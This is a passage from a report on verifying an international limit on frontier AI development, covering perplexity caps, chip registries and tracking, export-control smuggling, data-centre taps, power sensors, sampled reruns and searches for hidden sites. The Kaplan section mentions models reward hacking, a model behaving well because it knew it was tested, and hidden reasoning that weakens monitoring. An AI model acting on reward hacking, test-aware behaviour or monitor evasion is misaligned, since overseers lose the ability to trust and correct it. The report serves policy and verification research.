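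Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older models illustrate this well, with capability here measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

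| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Across 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best of these models. This suggests that a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, though the remaining pace could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the original. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry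 over to the leading companies, which might put far more effort into reinforcement learning if a cap left them no other route. Halving the pace would still be a large effect for one rule.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their perplexity look worse and lose almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text that contains a Z, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on that text is infinite too. An inspector would notice that trick, but Kaplan lists less obvious ones, such as changing how the model learns at the end of pretraining, or letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. The developer loses nothing by this because customers don't pay for low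 perplexity, but to score low on capability it would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors.

That argument works for companies but not for a government's covert project, which has no customers to lose.

The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would lead developers to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing the task as intended. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Kaplan admits this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, and may have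 behaved well for that reason. A stronger pretrained model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges this risk but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

No one can yet compare perplexity between companies. Fable 5.2 has a published loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra one of 0.761, but these figures don't show which model is better, since OpenAI used its own private code as the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which change the result. An inspector would need a common text that no developer had seen, and a standard unit such as loss per character. The developer would have to let this text into its data centre without reading it, and the inspector would have to test the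 model without being able to copy it.

The two companies' positions are closer than their dispute suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare and misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning, together with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and could be part of a larger package. All of these measures depend on the developer giving inspectors access, so inspectors have to track chips to find out whether a party has a second, undeclared project.

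### From factory to data centre

Chip tracking is feasible because very few companies can make the best chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. If the parties could not agree on how to monitor a factory, they could halt its production. China's chipmakers, such as Huawei, would have to accept the same inspectors as TSMC.

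Counting would start at the factory, where inspectors can check one company's figures against another's. Suppose a chip needs five stacks of memory. If the memory makers delivered 5.1 million stacks and the packaging plant reports one million finished chips, 100,000 stacks are left over, enough for another 20,000 chips. Some stacks will have broken during assembly, so inspectors would want to see the scrap.

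Each finished chip would then go into a registry with its serial number, owner and location. Every later sale would need an entry from both buyer and seller, and any transfer to a country outside the agreement would be forbidden unless the parties made an exception. Inspectors could then draw up a balance for each member state, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium and plutonium:

unaccounted chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

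Suppose a state has made 300,000 H100-equivalents, imported 900,000, exported 50,000 and destroyed 30,000. It should have 1,120,000 left, but it has declared only 1,100,000. Inspectors can find this gap of 20,000 from records alone, without searching any buildings. But if the production and import records could be wrong by 2%, the error could be as large as 24,000, and the state could plausibly blame the gap on bad bookkeeping. Inspectors can use a registry to detect a hidden stock of this size only if it is accurate to well under 2%, and the larger a country's legal stock, the more accurate the registry has to be.

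A country could easily hide chips by reporting working ones as scrap, since chips fail and owners replace old ones. If it retired 200,000 chips a year and also falsely reported a tenth of its working chips as scrap, the registry would soon be badly wrong. Even 20,000 false entries might go unnoticed among the real ones. Owners should therefore have to hand over the chips they report as scrap or let inspectors watch their destruction. Resale causes similar problems when a company goes bankrupt or a dealer breaks up servers for parts.

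Between inspections, a chip could report its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a built-in secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, a reply within four thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the key and put it in another device. The method can show that a chip is still in the right region, but not which building it is in. A chip that stops answering may be stolen, broken or switched off.

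In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification in exported AI chips. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing US calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A location check that one country imposes on another looks like espionage. Under an agreement, both sides would have to accept the mechanism on their own chips and be able to examine it.

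Scher and colleagues base their scheme on chips rather than a list of data centres because chips are specialised and come from few suppliers. Almost anyone can put up a building with a power supply, and an operator can move chips out of a listed building overnight. Sites near the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents may also be hard to find, because satellites reliably detect only sites with more than about 10,000, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The draft's inspectors would still use satellites and electricity records to look for chips bought before the registry existed.

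### How many chips have a known owner

Those older chips are a serious problem, since no agreement can start with a complete registry. Epoch AI has tried to identify the owners of the world's frontier AI chips from public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a company. A government with access to Nvidia's sales records should do considerably better.

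Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners, with the unknown owners holding somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions. Most may well be in ordinary use at firms that never published a figure. But a covert project with 20,000 H100s would account for less than half a percent of the 4.5 million, so the count cannot rule out dozens of such projects.

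Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. In a separate search limited to large sites, Epoch AI identified data centres that hold 15% of the chips, or about three million. A company's total in the ownership count could be correct even if some of its chips were at a site that nobody has identified. The missing 20,000 could therefore be among the 15.7 million as easily as among the rest.

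If an agreement tracked all new chips, inspectors would have to solve this problem only once, at the start. Each year of delay adds to the stock of chips they would later have to trace.

### Export controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and these export controls are the closest thing to a real trial of chip tracking. The trial is a hard one because no chip registry exists, the Chinese government has no duty to cooperate, and sellers in other countries make money by ignoring violations. Conditions would be more favorable under an agreement that both governments wanted to keep.

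C4ADS, a nonprofit in Washington that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to follow the chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, describes three routes:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the proper credentials.
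- Traders sent 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million.
- Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, bought $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price the 50 shipments contained roughly 440 chips, so the two documented routes account for about 500, far too few for a frontier project. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips named in the documents. Megaspeed matters more because its imports were worth enough to buy about 150,000 chips, and 13% of those would supply the missing 20,000. The company's unclear ownership is a reason to inspect its data centres, but it doesn't prove that any chips left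 them.

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for traces of restricted chips in AI models themselves. Antipov (2026) reports on the investigation, which DePue did for Unemployment Labs, in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. In PyTorch, a widely used software package, the order of those numbers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132, and the newer Blackwell chips, which the US government restricts more tightly, have 148 or 152. Training leaves a few of the starting numbers almost unchanged, so a published model can still contain a pattern from the chip that generated them.

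DePue searched about six trillion combinations of starting values and chip layouts. Six models from four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group) matched Blackwell. On an actual Blackwell chip, DePue reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost perfectly, including 445 exactly, but could not do so on an H100, which is a Hopper chip. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The latest models from several other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, still matched Hopper.

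This is strong evidence that somebody used a Blackwell chip to create DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting numbers, but weaker evidence about the rest of the training, which the company could have done on other chips. For the other five models, DePue could not fully exclude a specially configured AMD chip. The estimate that five of the training runs used about 12,000 Blackwell chips (range 7,000 to 22,000) depends on guesses about how long the runs took and how efficiently they used the chips.

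The method is of limited use for enforcement because it needs a published model, and a covert project would not publish one. A developer who knows about the method can also evade it by generating the starting numbers on an ordinary processor. It is most useful for checking a declared model against the hardware its developer claims to have used.

Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres, including in Southeast Asia, without importing any, so Blackwell patterns don't prove smuggling. A developer could train a forbidden model on chips in another country even if every chip were where a registry lists it, so operators would also have to report who their customers are.

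## Checking what declared data centres are used for

A registry can show that 100,000 chips are in a particular building, but not what they are computing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that neither permitted nor forbidden computations leave a physical trace for an inspector to find. Inspectors therefore have to collect evidence while the chips are working, or make the operator keep records that it can't alter later.

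A declared data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of peak speed, performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a forbidden run could take up just under 1% of one month's work. If the operator says that the data centre only runs finished models for customers, inspectors need to be able to notice a discrepancy of about that size.

### The declaration and the count

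The operator starts by reporting what the site did, which takes little new equipment. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), computing providers already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for commercial reasons. Under the audits proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a cloud company would report each customer's total twice a year, calculated as

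FLOP used = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation, the share of peak speed reached, is easy to misreport. An operator that reaches 40% and reports 35% has hidden an eighth of its computing. Customers could also split a large job among several cloud companies, which would have to pool their records to detect this. Bills and logs work well against a customer who deceives the cloud company, but are much weaker if the government, the cloud company and the customer cheat together, because they write all the records.

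Next, inspectors visit the data centres. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They could also fit each server with a seal that visibly breaks when someone opens the server. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares nuclear plants with their design plans, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest doing the same for data centres.

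If the member state had hidden its 20,000 missing H100-equivalents behind a false wall at this site, they would add about 32 megawatts to a load of about 160. An ordinary electricity meter would show the increase even if the inspectors missed the wall. But a chip that is in its proper place with its seal unbroken can still be training a forbidden model.

### Taps and sensors

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Complete copies would give inspectors the operator's models and its customers' conversations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a device that gives inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It reveals practically nothing about the data, but changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. The operator stores the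 original traffic, and if inspectors later ask about a hash, the operator must produce data that match it.

The devices would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world. To stop a cheat from hiding messages in the timing of data packets or in spare header fields, they would even out the timing and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides generate together. Optical splitters would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can check that they get only hashes. The design contains no processor that both sides have to trust.

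Taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building unnoticed, but they don't prevent the work. A government could keep a forbidden model at the site, use it for research, and let out only short answers that look like customer traffic. Taps between the chips would come closer to observing the work, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Inspectors would also need the keys if the chips encrypt their traffic.

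Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler precaution. Inspectors could divide the site's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. That leaves enough capacity to send answers to customers but not enough to train one large model across the site. This method needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors never have to see any code. A single group could still train a model by itself, but at 40% of peak speed it would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

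Power sensors on individual chips can provide separate evidence. A site's total power draw doesn't show whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation, but the rapid changes in a single chip's current contain more information. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work (idling and running a model) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When short bursts of training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

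These results are impressive for one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is a poor basis for an estimate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm at the same time, as would happen in a large training run.

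A dishonest operator can also corrupt the recording of permitted work used to calibrate the detector. In Kimpson's test, adding 90 seconds of training to a calibration recording of about 28 minutes made the detector completely miss one form of disguised training. It still raised no alarm on permitted work, so nobody would have noticed the failure. Testing the detector on a known piece of training exposes some such failures but not this one, because the detector still recognised undisguised training. Inspectors would have to control what the chips do during calibration. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector.

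### Rerunning a random sample

The hashes are most useful when inspectors compare them with the operator's log, which lists each job's model, input, output, chips and time. Inspectors pick some jobs at random, and the operator enters the stored data into a secure facility. A computer there checks that the data match the hashes and repeats the work. For training, it repeats a short stretch between two saved versions of the model. If an operator invented customer requests to account for time it spent on training, it would also have to invent the answers, and the declared model would probably give different ones. The operator might instead reuse old answers, so inspectors also have to look for duplicates.

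Suppose that 1% of the logged jobs are false. One random check misses them with probability 0.99, and 300 checks all miss them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 checks find at least one false job with about 95% probability. If a share f of the jobs is false, k checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the log, so a site with a billion jobs a month needs no more checks than one with a million. Detecting a smaller share of false jobs takes more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that detecting a share of 0.1% with 96% confidence takes 3,200.

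The calculation assumes that the operator commits to its log before learning which jobs the inspectors will pick, and that it can't predict their choice. Hashes can ensure the first, and a good source of random numbers can ensure the second. The calculation also assumes that a rerun detects every false job. If reruns detect only half of them, 300 checks have a 78% chance of success, and inspectors need about 600 to raise that to 95%.

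Inspectors should choose a random chip at a random moment and check what it was running, rather than choose random jobs from the operator's log. An operator could log a forbidden training run as one job among a million, and 300 checks of random jobs would have only a 0.03% chance of picking it. When inspectors sample chip time, a project that uses 1% of it has a 1% chance of being picked each time, however the operator divides up the log.

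Suppose the member state had declared the extra 20,000 H100-equivalents honestly but used the same amount of its declared hardware for a covert project. It would be misusing about 1.8% of the chip time at its declared sites, and about 165 checks would detect this with 95% probability. Chips it did not declare would not appear in any log.

Honest logs also contain errors. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so a model can give slightly different answers to the same question. Inspectors must allow for small differences, and a cheat may try to disguise violations as such differences. If one honest job in a thousand still fails its check, 300 checks of honest jobs have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors who run that many checks each month would get false alarms in about three months of every year.

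Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that a mismatch may come from cheating, a bug in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If innocent faults are common, a cheat can blame the equipment, but if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft therefore calls for tests beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like, and for an agreed procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was due to error or malice.

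The inspectors could begin that procedure by checking another 300 jobs. They should expect 0.3 failures on average if the first failure was an ordinary fault, and about three if 1% of the jobs are false. If doubts remain, Baker and colleagues suggest a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, then a temporary halt of the cluster.

### Keeping the operator's secrets

Rerunning a job requires the model and the customer's data, which the operator has good reasons to keep from a foreign inspector. Lawfare describes the solution, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other can confirm that the result is right without seeing anything else.

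In Baker and colleagues' version, the two sides divide control of the facility. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the result. The inspected side controls the room, blocks radio signals and checks everyone who leaves, so that only the result gets out. Cankaya's draft would not let confidential data leave the monitored data centre, even in encrypted form.

Checks can release very little information. If each check releases one bit, meaning pass or fail, 300 checks a month release 300 bits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 1.6 × 10¹² bits at two bytes per parameter, so copying it this way would take over 400 million years. Inspectors could still choose tests that reveal particular facts, such as whether a developer had used a certain military data set. The operator will therefore want to see the tests in advance, but then it can prepare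 for them. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some methods to public scrutiny and keeping others secret.

### Will a state attack the devices?

Any government with good hackers will be tempted to attack a tap or sensor on its own territory, where it controls the building and the electricity. It can also build copies of the equipment and practise on them in secret. The record of security hardware is worrying. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data inside chips.

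Cankaya's draft replies that a cheat who must stay hidden is easier to stop than an open attacker. An open attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, whereas a single failure exposes a secret cheat. Turning off a tap would also expose the cheat, so the tap has to keep producing believable hashes that match later reruns. Inspectors can make this harder by using very simple devices that nobody can reprogram, several taps from different suppliers whose hashes must agree, and guards or cameras that watch the equipment.

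If the risk of detection is independent each month, an attack with a 95% chance of staying hidden in any one month has only a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. But a state that has perfected its attack on copies of the device may take most of the risk on the first day, and if the attack works then, it may keep working. Using several devices raises a similar problem. An attack with a 10% chance of defeating each of three devices has only a 0.1% chance of defeating all three if their weaknesses are unrelated, but the chance is still 10% if they share one flaw. Cankaya's reply is convincing only if the devices differ enough in design, supplier and guards that one attack can't defeat them all.

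### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, extend this idea to the whole inspection regime. They describe six largely independent layers, each of which could eventually check a party's compliance on its own.

| Layer | Failure it can make up for | How it can fail itself |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips, which sign a record of their work | Imprecise measurements from outside the chip | Design flaws or back doors that nobody can repair after manufacture |
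| Network taps | AI chips that the inspectors can't trust | They see only part of the traffic unless manufacturers redesign nearby hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors, combined with reruns | Missing or unreadable network data | Small projects disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret tampering with devices, if staff know about it | The cheat involves only a few loyal people |
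| Interviews with staff | Employees who would not come forward on their own | People lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | An operator that refuses to cooperate | Evidence is hard for other countries to check |

The verification layers have to establish four things: the operator's reports are accurate, the reported work is allowed, the declared sites do no unreported work, and there are no undeclared sites. A party that cheats will choose the breach inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three conditions but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the party would use a hidden site, and the regime would have only about a 30% chance of catching it.

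The sampling formula also gives a rough estimate of how likely staff are to reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people, it is 26%. A government would choose those 30 for their loyalty, and it may need even fewer as AI takes over more of the research.

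Baker and colleagues think states could build all six layers, but expect that a cheat could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. They also only analyse projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This would cover the missing 20,000 chips but leave out many smaller projects that exceed the MIRI draft's limits.

### What is ready, and what it would cost

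In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from the Oxford Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses.

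They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but that states probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. Their scheme for data centres needs devices inside each data centre to produce cryptographic commitments, such as the hashes described above. It also needs a neutral data centre, which the parties build and guard together, for running tests on secret data.

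Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take several years. They say it is still unclear how difficult and expensive it would be to install network devices at scale, or how long it would take, so several months is best taken as a lower limit. They make pessimistic assumptions about politics and technology, but their timetable still depends on the major states wanting verification to work.

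By mid-2026, engineers had started small pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's project to combine network taps and reruns on one rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted test equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team is trying to defeat it and will publish the failures as well as the successes. A rack is a very small part of a site with 100,000 chips, but designers will learn more from attacks on real equipment than from another written proposal.

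Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which report or limit a chip's use, would give inspectors the most detailed view of how a data centre is used. Some chips already have confidential computing, which is meant to let several parties run approved code on private data without exposing it. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. If inspectors had to replace insecure chips, buying four million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

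Adding a secure processor next to existing chips would be much cheaper. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends reusing existing technology where possible, and examining whether a software update could let processors already in the equipment do this job. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Such a processor could also block forbidden work. Governments would worry that a rival could use this power to shut down their data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

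Experts disagree widely about how realistic these checks are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) reports estimates for hardware-enabled verification between rival states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

If governments needed a limit before the hardware was ready, they could switch chips off. Inspectors can disconnect a server, seal it and watch it with a camera without learning anything about the operator's models. But at $30,000 per chip, the example site's chips are worth $3 billion, and if they last five years, leaving them idle costs about $50 million a month. The chips also remain in the country, so a government that withdraws from the agreement can turn them back on the same day.

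| Measure | Cost | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count and seal chips | Low, mainly staff and travel | Visitors see the building and its hardware | Now |
| Cameras | Low, since data centres already use them | They show the layout and staff movements | Now |
| Switching chips off | About $50 million a month for 100,000 chips | Very low | Now |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Low | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets | Soon, with uncertain reliability |
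| Power sensors | Unknown, possibly one sensor for every chip | Low to moderate | Tested on single chips |
| Network taps and secure reruns | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | High, unless hashes and secure facilities work as intended | Small pilots |
| New security features inside chips | Up to $120 billion for four million replacements | Potentially the highest | Several years away |

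For the example site, Cankaya's target comes to $30 million to $300 million, which is a design goal rather than an estimate based on a finished system. The measures available now can establish that chips are present or switched off, but inspectors need less developed measures to check what a working chip is doing. An agreement that had to start next year would therefore have to be fairly crude, with whole groups of chips switched off and the rest under much weaker supervision.

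### A joint paper and two cautious governments

The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international dialogues on AI safety, published the paper by Shih and colleagues on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include scholars from China and the United States. Judging by the names of the paper's three approaches, oversight-based verification covers inspections, audits and interviews, proof-based verification covers hashes and private reruns, and infrastructure-based verification covers taps, sensors and secure chips. At the example site, the approaches depend on one another, because a hash is of little use if it comes from a compromised tap, and protecting the tap takes guards.

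The joint authorship shows that experts from both countries can describe the problem in the same terms, and the paper also discusses how to conduct research that both sides would trust. This would save negotiators time, but it doesn't commit either government, and the paper acknowledges that practical arrangements still require engagement with public authorities. Chinese interest extends beyond this paper. In August, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argued for tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that reveal no model weights or data. Dong teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing and doesn't speak for the government either.

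American advisers disagree about how far the official talks should go. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in August that the United States use them to prepare verification measures. A month earlier, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had argued for a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control-style negotiations. The governments have so far stayed closer to the second position. Bessent's 20 September proposal to Chinese officials for an AI incident alert system left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

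Even a willing Chinese government would have to decide who should negotiate the tests. Asia Society counted at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies in China with an interest in the subject, but no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. It expected the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce several overlapping channels between experts and officials rather than one arms-control treaty.

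## Searching for hidden data centres

The checks in the last chapter take place only at sites that a party has declared. The member state that left 20,000 H100-equivalents out of its declaration has not let inspectors near them, so other governments can find those chips only through signs visible from outside.

### Signs of a working site

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. An operator can hide the chips, but the building still needs a power supply and a way to release the heat. Someone also has to build or convert the site and buy the hardware, and technicians have to keep it running.

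| Sign | How others can notice it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Utility meters and sensors on power lines | Misses sites with their own generators |
| Heat | Infrared images | Many ordinary factories are warm too |
| Cooling equipment | Satellite and aerial photographs | Small sites use the same units as shops and offices |
| Construction | Satellite photographs, permits, vibration sensors | A data centre can look like any industrial building |
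| Purchases | Customs, bank and suppliers' records | Little help with chips bought long before the agreement |
| Staff | Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classifies most of these methods as national technical means, which a government can use without the suspect's permission. Energy monitoring may not belong in that group, because a government with no access to another country's electricity records would have to steal them, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the utility's cooperation as a requirement. Satellites need nobody's consent. Aircraft can capture more detail, but the suspect can close its airspace. Vibration sensors might pick up the fans and compressors of an underground site, but only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for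 searching a country.

Investigators can also look for large payments, since 20,000 chips at $30,000 each cost $600 million. Wasil and colleagues mention a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report of suspicious payments led investigators to an international bribery scheme and over $100 million in criminal proceeds. However, a government can pay through its own banks, and it may have bought the chips years earlier. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so the companies that supply those parts may know of a site that chip sellers don't.

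### All the chips in one building

Parshall estimates that an H100 in a working server uses about 1 kW, including its share of the processors, memory and fans around it. Cooling adds roughly 60%. At 1.6 kW per chip, 20,000 chips draw 32 MW continuously, as much as 26,000 American homes. The servers and cooling need at least 5,000 square metres. With the most efficient recent chips, the same computing power would still take about 19 MW.

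20,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in two years if they ran continuously at 40% of their peak speed for 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit speed used in the earlier examples, the total would be about half as large.

The period of two years comes from a calculation of when a training run stops being worthwhile. If chips, algorithms and budgets keep improving, a project that starts later can overtake one that takes too long. The longest run worth starting lasts

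T = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. For a world under something like the MIRI draft, Parshall assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year. As continuous rates these add up to about 0.49, so T is about two years. At today's rates, T is only four and a half months, and a project would need around 107,000 chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. Restrictions on research therefore give inspectors longer to search, but they also let a patient cheat manage with far fewer chips.

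A single 32 MW site would be conspicuous. The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The main clue is the cooling, because a 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

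This is one study, and it assumes that nobody tried to hide the sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones, and a determined state may be able to conceal larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The state could also put its chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that neighbours, utilities or statisticians would notice if a hidden load made up more than about a fifth of the total, so the factory would have to average roughly 150 MW or more. About fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much power, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. About half of them generate their own power. The sites are refineries, steel mills, metal smelters, chemical complexes and chip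 factories, all in industries that publish a great deal about what they consume and produce.

### Splitting the chips up

A cheating party can avoid needing one large site by using distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it for a while on its own share of the data, and then exchanges updates with the other sites. Because the sites communicate only occasionally, ordinary internet connections are enough. Nobody knows exactly how much efficiency this loses at the scale of frontier models. In the simulations Parshall uses, the loss is small unless there are many sites with little memory and slow links.

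Splitting 20,000 chips evenly among four sites would be enough to get below the satellites' detection limit, since each site would draw only about 8 MW. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a government hoping to break a treaty would happily pay 30% more for a training run split among 20 such sites. This is one reason they would rather track chips than look for buildings.

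Parshall asks whether the electricity grid could reveal even smaller sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the largest number that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW, roughly as much as 20 American households. A private home is therefore an unlikely location, but the site could be behind one of about 21 million commercial and industrial meters in the United States.

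A site with its own meter is fairly easy to pick out. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, and most of those use much less power at night than during the day. Load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for chips that train a model around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,100 buildings to visit. The sample is mostly universities and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different.

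If the chips share a meter with a larger host, such as a hospital or a factory, the host's power consumption can hide theirs. Under the one-fifth rule, 16 chips need a host that averages at least 128 kW, and the United States has about 235,000 of those. Parshall assumes that the meter can't show which host has the chips, so inspectors would have to choose at random.

### How many doors to knock on

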